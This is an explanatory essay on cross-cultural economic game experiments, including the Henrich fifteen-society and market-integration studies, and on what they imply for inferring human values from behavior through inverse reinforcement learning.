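# What economic games across cultures show about inferring human values from behavior

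## Economic games and how values are read from choices

Economic games are experiments in which people divide, pool or give up real money under fixed rules, usually without learning who the other players are. Economists used them to test their field's old assumption that people try to earn as much as they can and expect others to do the same. Anthropologists and psychologists later took the games from university laboratories to villages, herding camps and cities, and found that fairness and cooperation vary a good deal from place to place.

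The results bear on artificial intelligence (AI) because one way to give an AI system human values is to have it infer them from people's behavior. In the games, people visibly give up money to be fair, without most of the complications of ordinary life. But what a player does with ten dollars may reflect a lasting concern for other people, or only the rules of that game, the experimenter's wording and the player's guess about a stranger.

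### Four games

In the ultimatum game, two players divide a sum of money called the stake. Suppose the stake is $10. The proposer offers the responder part of it, say $3. If the responder accepts, the responder gets $3 and the proposer gets $7. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. If both players care only about money, the responder accepts any positive offer, and the proposer, expecting this, offers the smallest amount the rules allow.

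Among students in rich countries, by contrast, the mean offer is usually 42 to 48 percent of the stake and the most common offer is an even split, according to Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2004) in *Overview and Synthesis*. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen pooled 37 papers in a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) and found a mean offer of 40 percent and a rejection rate of 16 percent. Responders in rich Western societies reject offers under 20 percent about half the time, according to Krakovská, Hanel and Broom (2025) in *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game*.

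In the dictator game, one player divides the $10 and the other cannot reject the split. A self-interested dictator keeps all of it. Among students that is typically the most common choice, but the average gift is well above zero. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis of both games, puts the mean offer at 30.6 percent for dictators and 42.6 percent for ultimatum proposers. The 30.6 percent figure gives more weight to precise studies and adjusts for publication bias; the simple average across the dictator studies is about 25 percent.

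In a public goods game, each player gets a sum of money and decides how much of it to put in a common pot. Say four players have $20 each, and the experimenter doubles the pot and shares it equally among them. Fehr (2004), in *Social Norms Human Cooperation*, points out that with these amounts everyone ends with $20 if nobody contributes and $40 if everybody contributes everything. But each dollar in the pot returns only 50 cents to the person who put it there. Someone who keeps the $20 while the other three give everything ends with $50, and the others get $30 each. A self-interested player therefore contributes nothing, whatever the rest do. According to a summary by Henrich and colleagues, students contribute 40 to 60 percent on average, but the most common choice is to give nothing and the next most common is to give everything.

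The third-party punishment game adds an observer to the dictator game. One player divides $100 with another, and the observer, who has $50, can pay to fine the divider three dollars for each dollar spent. If the divider keeps everything and the observer spends $10, the observer ends with $40, the divider with $70 and the recipient with nothing. A self-interested observer spends nothing, and a self-interested divider who foresees this keeps all $100. In *Fairness Without Punishment*, Henrich and Henrich ran a version of the game with students at Emory University in Atlanta. Of these students, 55 percent would pay to punish an offer of zero, 30 percent would punish an offer of one-fifth, and nobody punished an even split.

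The Emory students' mean offers were 41 percent in the ultimatum game, 32 percent in the dictator game and 27 percent when an observer could fine greedy dividers. The last figure is odd because the threat of a fine ought to raise offers, if anything. A five-point drop in one student sample would mean little, but Henrich and Henrich describe the same drop as a recurrent pattern across their project's sites. Whatever led people to give in the dictator game did not fully carry over to a game that differed only in having an observer.

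### Where an offer of 40 percent comes from

Four terms are easily confused. A revealed preference is the preference that would account for a person's choices if they chose consistently. It summarizes behavior but does not identify the motive behind it. A social preference is one such motive, a person's own concern for what others receive, independent of what anyone expects of that person. A social norm is a shared expectation of what people do and ought to do in a given situation, and a person may follow it out of conviction, out of habit or to avoid trouble with others. A belief is what a player takes to be true, in these games mostly about what others will do.

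Choices in economic games depend on people's beliefs about the other players as well as on their values. Fehr argues that human cooperation rests largely on a norm of conditional cooperation, roughly "I contribute if the others do". Two people can hold that norm equally firmly, yet only one contributes because the other expects the group to be stingy. An observer would be wrong to infer from the second person's zero contribution that he is selfish, since it reflects what he expects of the group.

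Proposers can offer the same $4 out of $10 for different reasons. One may care how the stranger does. Another may be happy to keep all $10 but fear that the responder will reject the offer. A third may be following a rule from elsewhere in life, such as sharing windfalls more or less evenly, without giving the recipient much thought. And some misunderstand the game, believing for example that the responder will have a turn to divide the money next.

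Fear of rejection is a plausible explanation for generous offers. At Emory, responders stated in advance which offers they would accept, and Henrich and Henrich used their answers to calculate which offer would earn a proposer the most. It was 30 percent, which would earn 59 percent of the stake on average, while an offer of 40 percent would earn 54 percent. A wholly selfish student who knew how likely the others were to accept each offer would therefore offer 30 percent, and one who wanted to play it safe could offer 40 percent at an average cost of only 5 percent of the stake.

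Henrich and colleagues describe a case in which a safe offer and a risky one earn the proposer the same amount on average. Suppose a proposer is sure that an offer of 40 percent will be accepted and thinks that an offer of 10 percent has a two-thirds chance. The first leaves the proposer 60 percent for certain. The second leaves 90 percent two times out of three, which also averages 60 percent. A proposer who dislikes risk will make the larger offer even without being generous. Henrich and colleagues doubt that this explains the offers in the small-scale societies they studied, because most of the groups would have had to be implausibly averse to risk. For students, though, they report the general view that offers come fairly close to what would maximize income.

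The dictator game helps because the responder can't veto the offer, so the proposer has no veto to fear. Suppose the same proposer plays as dictator. If the gift falls from $4 to nothing, fear of a veto explains the original offer. If it stays at $4, fear probably had little to do with it. If it falls to $3, which is roughly the drop seen in the averages, the natural reading is that $3 is giving for its own sake and the other dollar is strategic. *Social preferences across different populations* calls this extra amount a "strategic gift", which brings the offer up to the least the proposer thinks the responder will accept. On the pooled estimates, the strategic gift is 12 percent of the stake.

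This subtraction is useful but limited, partly because the gap varies between countries. The same meta-analysis predicts a gap of nearly 18 points in the most economically developed countries in its data and 6 points in the least developed, where it is too small to distinguish statistically from zero. (Researchers in richer countries also ran more of their games in laboratories, so the effects of wealth and setting are hard to separate.) A correction based on American students could therefore be wrong elsewhere. The subtraction also cannot separate generosity from a sharing rule, because both predict a positive dictator gift. Nor does it detect confusion, since a player who misread one game may well misread the next.

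### Inferring a reward from actions

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method AI systems use to make this kind of inference from data. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and the system learns by trial and error which behavior scores highest. The inverse method takes observed behavior and looks for a reward function that would explain it. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare it with economists' older work on estimating preferences from choices, and show that the two fields have arrived at similar mathematics. Both approaches assume that people act for the reward they expect, now and later, given their beliefs about what each action will lead to.

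The inference combines a record of actions with an assumption about how people choose, and produces an inferred reward. The assumption usually allows for people making mistakes. In a common version, called Boltzmann rationality, the chance of choosing an action *a* is proportional to exp(β*R*(*a*)), where *R*(*a*) is the reward from the action and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person comes to choose the best option almost every time.

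If a dictator plays many rounds and splits evenly three times as often as keeping everything, then under this assumption β times the difference in reward between the two options equals the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. The choices determine only that product, so a strong preference for sharing acted on carelessly can produce the same choices as a weak preference acted on carefully. Many different rewards can fit the same behavior, which Rawat and Rust count among the basic problems of both fields.

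The values inferred from choices therefore depend a good deal on the model of how people choose. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that small biases in behavior, if deliberately constructed to do so, can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also proved that, under reasonable assumptions, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, which they consider the more important result.

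The method also assumes that people choose almost optimally, but people in an experiment are often new to the task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies how to infer preferences from someone who is still learning. One kind of learner it analyzes makes mistakes whose average loss shrinks toward zero over time. An observer of such a learner can work out which action is best, but has no general guarantee of recovering how much better it is than the alternatives. A villager or student who plays the ultimatum game once has barely started to learn. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that inexperienced players make larger offers, so some of what looks like generosity in a first game may come from unfamiliarity.

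Some values are hard to write down directly. A programmer can specify the reward for chess as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. But it is unclear what reward would teach a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg, an example Rawat and Rust borrow from earlier work on robots, and fairness is presumably even harder to specify. Rawat and Rust's example of inferring preferences at scale is Google Maps, whose researchers fitted a route preference function to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. The researchers could infer from the trips how travelers trade traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery, so engineers did not have to set those weights by hand.

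*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) makes a similar case for language models but acknowledges that the human behavior they would learn from is often inconsistent. Developers already train these models on human judgments, typically by asking people which of two answers they prefer. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) contrasts this method with inverse reinforcement learning, which uses demonstrations of behavior.

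A system that imitates people would be simpler, but imitation gives little guidance in situations unlike those in the record, whereas a correct reward function should still apply. Rawat and Rust illustrate this with Danish car taxes, which have been so high for so long that past sales offer little direct evidence of what a tax cut would do. Economists estimated what buyers wanted under the high tax and then calculated what the same buyers would do under a lower one. An AI system that had learned fairness from dictator games would have to extrapolate much further, since hardly anyone outside a laboratory ever faces the dictator's choice.

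*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a reward inferred from behavior in existing surroundings may no longer apply once an AI system changes those surroundings. It also objects to treating facts about behavior as standards for machines. Students often keep all the money in a dictator game, but it does not follow that an AI system should do so on their behalf.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) also points out that a list of utilities can record that Miriam values being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values the vaccine because it prevents flu. If the vaccine stopped working, Miriam would lose interest in it, but a system that had only the list would keep booking her appointments. Similarly, a person who shares to avoid a quarrel and a person who shares out of concern would behave differently once the risk of a quarrel disappeared.

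### Five checks for a stable value

An inferred concern is useful to an AI system to the extent that it survives a change of circumstances. Five changes matter most for the games, and a concern that survives them all counts here as a stable value:

- Time: do the same people, or the same community, choose alike months or years later?
- Frame: do they choose alike when the experimenter describes the game differently and leaves the payoffs unchanged?
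- Task: does the concern turn up in another game that gives it room?
- Daily life: does it match what people do outside the experiment? (Researchers call this external validity.)
- Repeat measurement: do other researchers, with their own staff and procedures, get the same answer?

Failure means something different in each case. People's lives change, so a community that shares less after ten years may have sincerely valued sharing at the start, and the remedy is to measure again. A change in choices when only the framing differs is harder to excuse, because the money is the same. *Social preferences across different populations* excluded experiments that called the recipient a "partner", or the players "buyers" and "sellers", because such names can influence decisions. The averages it reports therefore come from games with deliberately neutral labels, which are seldom found in daily life.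 Krakovská and colleagues are less concerned about context, because they read the evidence as showing that it does not change play much. They add that researchers still dispute whether proposers become greedier when led to feel entitled to the role.

There is already some evidence on the task check from the Emory students, who made their dictator and ultimatum offers in the same session. The correlation between the two offers was 0.42, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Henrich and Henrich call this considerable consistency, which is rather generous. One offer accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the other, the result fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and they expect back-to-back play to give an upper bound on the correlation. Some mismatch between the offers is inevitable, though, because ultimatum offers also depend on how much each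 player fears rejection.

Changing the options can also affect how much people give. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) rechecked a large meta-analysis, Engel's *Dictator games* (2011), and confirmed most of it, but found that dictators give less when the rules also let them take money from the other player. A reward inferred only from games of giving would not reflect this.

A group's average choice can be a poor guide to the values of its members. In one public goods experiment in Michigan, which Henrich and colleagues include for comparison, players left an average of 43 percent of the available money in the common pot. But 33 percent of them took all they could and 26 percent took nothing, so the average describes rather few of them. The same caution applies to comparisons between societies. Mean ultimatum offers in the fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 percent, yet a player's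 group accounted for only about 12 percent of the variance in individual offers. The rest was variation among members of the same group, and sex, age, schooling and relative wealth did not predict it across the sample.

An AI assistant that acts for one person needs that person's value, and the group's average is a poor substitute. A system that sets rules for a whole community might be able to use the average, if it is stable. On every one of the checks, the average can pass while individual values fail, or the reverse. For example, a village's mean offer could be the same ten years later even if the generous people had all become stingy and the stingy people generous.

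## Ultimatum offers in fifteen small-scale societies

In 1991 the economist Alvin Roth and colleagues compared how university students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem and Tokyo played the ultimatum game, with 27 to 30 pairs of players in each city, and found only modest differences. A later experiment with students in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, had similar results. These findings gave economists some reason to think that people everywhere play the game in much the same way, but all the players were students, so the experiments could not show whether people outside universities would play that way too.

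The first clear exception came from the Machiguenga, who live mainly from slash-and-burn gardens in the Peruvian Amazon. *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) describes how the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the game there with 21 pairs for a stake worth 2.3 days' wages. The mean offer was 26 percent and the most common was 15 percent. More than three-quarters of the offers were below 30 percent, yet responders refused only one. Henrich then repeated the procedure with graduate students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He knew these students personally, as ethnographers usually know the people they study, so acquaintance with him alone was unlikely to explain a difference. The students' mean offer was 48 percent and their most common offer was 50 percent.

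### The fifteen-society project

The Machiguenga result might have been a fluke. In November 1997 a research network of the MacArthur Foundation brought twelve field researchers and several economists to UCLA for three days to redesign the games for remote places and players who could not read. The researchers then ran the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies in twelve countries. They also ran public goods games in some of these societies and dictator games in three. Each player played once, with an anonymous partner, and divided a stake worth at least a day's wages.

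| Society | Researcher | Pairs | Stake (days' wages) | Mean offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | Alvard | 19 | 10 | 57% | see below |
| Aché, Paraguay | Hill, Gurven | 51 | 1 | 48% | 0 |
| Shona, Zimbabwe | Barr | 117 | 1 | 44% | 9 |
| Orma, Kenya | Ensminger | 56 | 1 | 44% | 2 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | Tracer | 30 | 1.4 | 43% | 8 |
| Achuar, Ecuador | Patton | 14 | 1 | 43% | 2 |
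| Sangu, Tanzania | McElreath | 40 | 1 | 41% | 6 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | Tracer | 25 | 1.4 | 38% | 10 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | Gurven | 70 | 1.2 | 37% | 0 |
| Kazakhs, Mongolia | Gil-White | 10 | 8 | 36% | 0 |
| Torguuds, Mongolia | Gil-White | 10 | 8 | 35% | 1 |
| Mapuche, Chile | Henrich | 31 | 1 | 34% | 2 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | Marlowe | 55 | 3 | 33% | 13 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | Henrich, Smith | 21 | 2.3 | 26% | 1 |
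| Quichua, Ecuador | Patton | 15 | 1 | 25% | 0 |

Some of these figures are less reliable than others. With ten pairs, as in Mongolia, a single unusual proposer can move the mean by several points. In Lamalera, a whaling community, Michael Alvard used packs of cigarettes instead of money so that the game would not look like gambling. He also showed responders invented offers of 10 to 50 percent in place of the real ones, and they refused four of the 20.

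*In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), the project's first report, by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, differs in places from the 2005 table. It gives the Aché mean offer as 51 percent, and it lists no refusals for the Achuar and two for the Quichua, where the 2005 table has the reverse. John Patton had paired Achuar and Quichua players at random, so perhaps one report listed refusals under the proposer's group and the other under the responder's.

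### Small offers accepted, large offers refused

In several societies, responders accepted even low offers. Tsimane responders accepted all 70 offers, though nearly half were for 30 percent of the stake or less. More than half of the offers to Quichua responders were also that low, and they accepted every one. In about half of the fifteen societies, responders' refusals fit the self-interest prediction, which students reliably violate. The Hadza, by contrast, refused 43 percent of offers of 20 percent of the stake or less.

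Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some proposers offered more than half, and responders refused these offers about as often as offers below half. Students hardly ever do either. Henrich and colleagues attribute this behavior to local gift-giving customs. In Au and Gnau villages, as in much of Melanesia, a person who accepts a gift, even an unsolicited one, owes a return. The giver may demand it at an awkward time or in an awkward form, such as political support, and unpaid debts put the receiver in a subordinate position. People therefore often turn down very large gifts.

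On this account, a responder who refuses 60 percent of the stake is avoiding a debt that is missing from the experimenter's payoff table, not acting out of spite or confusion. But the game was anonymous, so no proposer could have collected. Either the habit of wariness carried over to a setting where it had no use, or the players doubted that the game was anonymous. In a commentary printed with the 2005 article, Roger Sullivan and Henry Lyle favor the second explanation. They point out that the Au, the Gnau and the Hadza, who had the highest refusal rates, are also the groups that the researchers describe as having the least privacy.

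### Five conclusions and their support

Henrich and colleagues concluded that people in no society played entirely as self-interest predicts, and that groups differed far more than earlier studies had found. Reliance on markets and the gains from cooperating outside the family explained a substantial part of the differences between groups. Individual traits did not consistently explain how people played. The way people played often resembled patterns of everyday life.

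The evidence against self-interest is less decisive for proposers than it looks. In societies with enough refusals to estimate which offer would earn a proposer the most, mean offers were generally higher than that amount, though those of the Hadza and the Sangu farmers were close to it. Even among the Shona, where the explanation required the least risk aversion, it would account for the excess only if a proposer valued a 50% chance of $9 at no more than a certain four cents. When the researchers measured attitudes to risk directly among the Mapuche and the Sangu, they found that people liked gambles.

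Proposers did not know how often responders would refuse, and Henrich and colleagues concede that pessimism about refusals could account for the offers. They resampled their data 1,000 times to see how high the most profitable offer might plausibly be. The highest estimate was 25 percent for the Machiguenga, whose actual mean offer was 26 percent, and 33 percent for the Mapuche, whose mean was 33.5. A selfish but pessimistic proposer in either society would therefore have offered about as much as people actually did.

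Dictator games are better evidence of players' values than ultimatum games, because the recipient cannot refuse the offer. Mean gifts were 31 percent of the stake among the Orma, 32 percent among the Tsimane and 20 percent among the Hadza, and few or no players kept everything. These results cover only three of the fifteen societies and do not include the Machiguenga.

The researchers also warn that refusals were too few for precise estimates. Small changes in who refused what would shift the most profitable offer a good deal. They could make no estimate for the Aché, the Tsimane, the Kazakhs and the Quichua, because nobody in those groups refused an offer. The Aché data are especially uninformative because almost all their offers were near half, so hardly anyone had a low offer to refuse.

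The researchers found only scattered effects of individual traits on offers. Orma who did some wage work offered more than those who did none, but wage work made no difference in six other societies. Tsimane men offered somewhat more than women. Wealth mattered in one of twelve datasets. Where a person lived mattered more. Among the Tsimane, the best predictor of an offer was the player's village. The researchers acknowledge that they may have measured the wrong individual traits, which seems likely enough given how much members of the same group differed from each other.

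The parallels with everyday life are the most appealing of the findings and the hardest to assess. Lamalera's whalers divide each catch by elaborate rules among crew, sailmakers and others, and their proposers mostly split the stake evenly or gave away more than half. Successful Aché hunters leave their kill outside camp for others to find and share, and 79 percent of Aché proposers offered either half or 40 percent. The Machiguenga cooperate little beyond the family and offered little. However, the researchers found these parallels after seeing the results, and with rich descriptions of fifteen societies one can probably find a custom to match almost any offer. In reply to the commentaries they report that most participants did not spontaneously connect the games with anything in their lives. (The Orma, who likened the public goods game to a village collection, were an exception.)

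Anthropologist Eric Alden Smith gathered evidence from the project's own field reports against the match between game behavior and daily life. Among the Aché, generosity in the games was unrelated to how much individuals or households shared food. Among both the Aché and the Tsimane, a person's ultimatum offer did not predict what that person contributed in a public goods game. Mean offers and mean contributions were correlated across societies (0.79), but the comparison covered only six. The group averages therefore give some evidence of a stable value, but the individual results show neither consistency across games nor, where it was measured, a link to daily life.

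Henrich and colleagues argue that people may learn most of their dispositions from those around them, so what distinguishes one group from another need not distinguish members of the same group. This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't help us learn what a particular Aché hunter values.

### From 68 percent to 47

In 2001 Henrich and colleagues reported that market integration and the payoffs to cooperation together explained 68 percent of the variance in group mean offers. Their 2005 figure was 47 percent. Neither figure covers the much larger variation in offers within groups.

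Differences in method may explain part of the gap. The 2005 figure is adjusted for the number of explanatory factors, which lowers it, and the earlier report does not specify whether its figure is adjusted. The market measure also changed. In 2005 it was the average of rankings for market use, settlement size and political complexity.

The ranks are subjective. The field researchers stood in a line, compared the society each had studied with those of the people next to them, and swapped places until nobody needed to move. Some of the ranks also seem to have changed. The Achuar and the Shona have the lowest rank for payoffs to cooperation, 1, in the 2005 table, but both have a 5 in a preprint of the article, *'Economic Man' in Cross-cultural Perspective*.

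A regression on the means and ranks in the 2005 table, with the Sangu and the Shona each split in two as the researchers did, reproduces the 47 percent. Changing the ranks of the Achuar and the Shona from 1 to 5 raises the result to about 66 percent. The ranks of these two peoples may therefore account for most of the difference between the reports, and it is unclear which ranks are right. Either way, seventeen data points and hand-made rankings are a weak basis for predicting how an eighteenth group would play. The later test of the market hypothesis used measured quantities instead of rankings.

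The choice of rank also affects one of Smith's objections. The Achuar and the Quichua live in one community and intermarry, yet the Achuar offered 43 percent and the Quichua 25. Smith objected that the index could not explain this gap because the two groups had the same rank for cooperation, but with the preprint's ranks it could. Patton's explanation was that the Achuar coalition was more stable at the time, and Smith adds that the groups' relative generosity shifted when the stability of the two coalitions later reversed.

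### Objections about method

Richard Sosis, an anthropologist who runs similar games, worried that the researchers had not all run the same experiment. Only some paid a fee for showing up, and some explained the game to a group that could chat while waiting, while others went from house to house. Kim Hill compared the game to the way the Aché divide the fat of a hunted animal, and Patton invited his players to a *minga*, a gathering for cooperative work. Sosis noted that the societies with fees and group gatherings tended to have higher offers. He had become wary of small differences in procedure after pizza arrived early at one of his own sessions and the students who ate together before playing were markedly more trusting.

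Henrich and colleagues reply that his list omits the UCLA students, who offered 48 percent although Henrich had instructed them one by one. Henrich had also tried both group and individual instruction among the Machiguenga and found no difference. Their best argument is that large gaps remained when the researcher and the procedure were the same. Henrich got mean offers of 26 percent from the Machiguenga, 34 from the Mapuche and 48 at UCLA, and Patton got 25 and 43 from two groups in a single community. They add that a second round of games with uniform procedures produced a similar range. Differences in procedure therefore did not create the whole pattern, though they could still account for a gap of a few points between two societies in the table. The economist Vernon Smith reported that American undergraduates' mean offers varied between 28 and 44 percent depending on the setup.

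Gerd and Thalia Gigerenzer argued that the ultimatum game has a third player, the experimenter. Players were anonymous to each other but not to the person who brought the money, recorded the choices and kept the stake if the responder rejected the offer. A proposer might give generously to impress the experimenter.

The researchers answer that the time they had spent in a community beforehand, from 1 to 75 months, did not predict offers. They also point out that a wish to impress the experimenter should have raised offers, but most of the societies offered less than students did. Their test among the Mapuche is less reassuring because the experimenter's identity affected how people played. The test used a different cooperation game and four experimenters, and players cooperated less when the experimenter was a Chilean man who was not Mapuche. Henrich's presence made no difference, so a foreign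 anthropologist may well not influence players.

### Values, beliefs or norms

A model of fairness fitted to one of these societies would give bad advice in another. A system that had learned from UCLA students would advise a Machiguenga proposer to offer half, which would cost the proposer about a third of the stake, since Machiguenga responders nearly always accepted 15 percent. If a system that had learned from the Machiguenga advised a student to offer 15 percent, the responder would quite likely refuse. Either system would also make wrong predictions about the Au if it assumed that responders always prefer more money, because Au responders sometimes rejected offers of more than half.

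The Machiguenga may value fairness less than students do, but their offers have other possible explanations. They may have expected, correctly, that responders would accept very little. Or they may have had no norm for dividing a windfall with a stranger and so treated the money as theirs. Toshio Yamagishi, a psychologist, suggested in his commentary that people in different societies could share the same preference for fairness and differ only in whether they see the game as an exchange to which fairness applies. The Achuar and Quichua games come closest to separating these explanations. Patton mixed the pairs, so proposers from both peoples faced the same chance of refusal. The gap between their offers therefore cannot come from a real difference in that chance, though it could come from different beliefs about it.

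Henrich and colleagues admit that their experiments cannot settle which social preferences are at work, or whether beliefs about the game produced the behavior instead. Yet they also welcome a much stronger reading by the philosophers Edouard Machery, Daniel Kelly and Stephen Stich, which is hard to reconcile with that admission. The philosophers take the games as a clear case of fundamental moral disagreement, which would persist even if everyone agreed on the facts. They argue that all the players heard the same simple rules, so differences in factual belief could not explain the different offers. But players who knew the rules may still have disagreed a great deal about what responders would accept and whether the neighbors would hear about the offer.

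Which explanation is right would matter for an AI system that acts for people from several societies. If the players disagree about what is fair, better information will not bring their offers together, and someone has to decide whose standard applies. If they differ mainly in what they expect, telling proposers how often responders refuse each offer should narrow the gap. Proposers in the fifteen societies did not have that information.

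## Market integration and fairness

The first project tested the market hypothesis with rankings that field researchers had agreed on by standing in a line and swapping places. In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues tested it again with measured quantities. They ran the dictator, ultimatum and third-party punishment games with 2,148 people in fifteen populations, ten of them new to the research. They expected larger offers where people depended more on markets.

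### One script and a food survey

Critics had complained that the researchers in the first project did not all run the same experiment, so this time they shared a script. They chose adults at random, paid each about a fifth of a day's wage for turning up, and set the stake at one day's wage, which was $50 in rural Missouri and around $2 in many other places. They explained each game to the group and again to every player alone, and players had to answer two test questions in a row correctly before they could play. Local assistants looked away while players made their choices.

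Responders in the ultimatum game now had to state in advance which offers they would refuse. In the Missouri pilot, some of them thought a refusal would push the proposer to offer more. The researchers therefore told later players that the offer was already written on the sheet face down in front of them.

The team also tried to keep players from conferring. In separate experiments after the first project, young activists in some villages had told everyone to split the ultimatum stake evenly, and nearly everyone did. The researchers were right to discard those data for their purpose, but a rule that a whole village agrees on may be no worse a guide to its values than the choices of villagers forbidden to talk to each other.

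To measure market integration, the researchers asked households what they had eaten in the past 24 hours and how much of it they had bought. They converted the quantities to calories and averaged the bought share over each community. This is a great improvement on the ranks, but it covers only food purchases. The Au of Papua New Guinea bought 1 percent of their calories yet planted about half of their land with crops for sale. The researchers also recorded how often people bought goods to resell, but dropped this measure because few people did so. It had almost no correlation with the bought share of calories (−0.1). The hypothesis is about dealing with strangers, but the bought share also includes food bought from relatives.

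### Fifteen data points

| Population | Calories bought | Mean community size | Dictator offer | Ultimatum offer | Third-party game offer | Lowest ultimatum offer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza, Tanzania | 0% | 43 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 17% |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 1% | 309 | 41% | 44% | 33% | 20% |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 7% | 314 | 26% | 27% | 20% | 7% |
| Yasawa, Fiji | 21% | 109 | 35% | 40% | 27% | 7% |
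| Shuar, Ecuador | 22% | 498 | 35% | 37% | 37% | 7% |
| Sursurunga, Papua New Guinea | 24% | 186 | 41% | 51% | 37% | 25% |
| Gusii, Kenya | 28% | 4,063 | 33% | 40% | 36% | 38% |
| Maragoli, Kenya | 43% | 3,843 | 35% | 25% | 34% | 30% |
| Dolgan and Nganasan, Siberia | 63% | 612 | 37% | 43% | – | 17% |
| Samburu, Kenya | 69% | 2,000 | 40% | 35% | 31% | 6% |
| Isanga, Tanzania | 70% | 1,500 | 36% | 38% | 33% | 7% |
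| Orma, Kenya | 72% | 125 | 42% | – | – | – |
| Sanquianga, Colombia | 82% | 1,931 | 47% | 48% | 43% | 12% |
| Accra, Ghana | 100% | (workplaces) | 42% | 44% | 28% | 13% |
| Rural Missouri, United States | 100% | 1,813 | 47% | 48% | – | 28% |

The prediction held in the dictator game. The share of calories bought accounts for 52 percent of the variation in mean offers, a correlation of 0.72. But this comparison has only fifteen data points, regardless of how many people played, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.4 to 1.0.

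With so few data points, a couple of populations can strongly affect the result. The Au and the Sursurunga, both from Papua New Guinea, weaken the pattern because they bought little and offered a lot. Henrich and colleagues had recruited the Sursurunga to see whether the Au's odd behavior would turn up elsewhere in the region, and it did. Without the Au, the share of variation explained rises to 71 percent. Much of the pattern depends on the Hadza and the Tsimane. Leaving both out of the published means lowers the correlation to about 0.58 and the share of variation explained from half to a third, though this is a harsh test because it removes the two lowest offers.

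The 52 percent applies only to the dictator game. The same calculation on the published means gives a correlation of 0.43 across fourteen populations for the ultimatum game and 0.31 across twelve for the third-party game. Correlations of that size in samples this small could easily be due to chance. Papua New Guinea again lowers the correlation for the ultimatum game, which is 0.72 without its two populations. Either the market hypothesis holds with a regional exception, which the gift-giving customs described earlier explain reasonably well, or it is much weaker than the dictator game result suggests.

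Five populations, counting Missouri, had also taken part in the first project, so comparing the two gives some idea of how stable these means are. The mean Au ultimatum offer was 43 percent in the first project and 44 in the second. But the mean Orma dictator gift rose from 31 to 42 percent, and the mean Tsimane ultimatum offer fell from 37 to 27. Henrich and colleagues consider their earlier ultimatum findings replicated at four sites, which seems generous for the Tsimane. Procedures changed between the projects, so these shifts may not reflect changes in the people. Even so, the 11-point shift among the Orma is about half the range of dictator means in the table.

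### Effects of markets, religion and community size

The main analysis uses individual offers and controls for age, sex, schooling, income, wealth, household size and community size. The estimates below are in percentage points of the stake, with 95 percent ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

| Predicted change in offer | Dictator | Ultimatum | Third-party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community buys 20 points more of its calories | +3.4 (2.0 to 4.8) | +2.0 (0.6 to 3.3) | +2.2 (0.5 to 3.9) |
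| Player is Christian or Muslim | +6.4 (−0.7 to 13.4) | +10.4 (5.2 to 15.7) | +0.5 (−5.5 to 6.4) |

People in a community that buys all its food are predicted to offer about 17 points more in the dictator game than people in a community that buys none. That is a large difference between communities, but individual offers in the sample have a standard deviation of 19 points, and all nine predictors together explain only about a tenth of the variation in them.

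The ranges for the market estimates are probably too narrow, because they treat each player as separate evidence even though players in the same community share one market figure. Henrich and colleagues reran the analysis assuming that only whole populations are independent, and added controls for continent. The market estimates for dictator and ultimatum offers grew slightly and remained statistically significant. But standard errors calculated this way tend to be too small with only a dozen or so groups, so the check is only partly reassuring. It also leaves out Accra, the only city in the sample, for lack of wealth data.

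The effect of religion is much less certain. Only 11 percent of the sample followed a local religion or none, including all of the Hadza. The effect on offers disappears when the analysis controls for continent, but returns when it covers only the African populations. Henrich and colleagues call their conclusion tentative.

Community size predicted punishment but not offers. In the statistical model, as a community grows from 50 people to 5,000, the most common response changes from accepting anything to punishing every offer below half. Henrich and colleagues reason that gossip and reputation deter bad behavior in a small village but not in a large one, where people must punish offenders themselves. In the ultimatum game, however, the pattern across populations depends on two Kenyan peoples, the Gusii and the Maragoli. Their communities were about twice the size of any others, and the same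 researcher ran the games in both. Using the published means, the correlation between community size and the lowest acceptable offer is 0.58 with these two peoples included and −0.08 without them. In the third-party game, the correlation remains when they are excluded.

### How markets could make people fairer

The causal claim has several steps:

1. For most of human history, trade with outsiders was dangerous, because neither side could count on fair treatment.
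2. Where people came to share norms of fair dealing with strangers, trade became cheaper and more frequent. Groups with such norms prospered, and other groups copied them or were absorbed.
3. People who grow up in these places learn the norms, and after following them every day come to want to follow them.
4. In an anonymous cash game, players know only that their partner comes from the same village, so they cannot apply the rules they have for relatives, friends or creditors. They therefore fall back on whatever norm they have for people outside such relationships, and those from market societies share.

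The third step is to infer a value from a custom. The dictator game is the best evidence for this step, since people in market societies gave more even when nobody could refuse or punish them. In the ultimatum and third-party games, proposers might have offered more only because they faced a greater threat, so Henrich and colleagues added each population's average demands to the analysis. The market estimates did not change. This accounts for the actual threat, but proposers respond to the threat they expect, which may be different.

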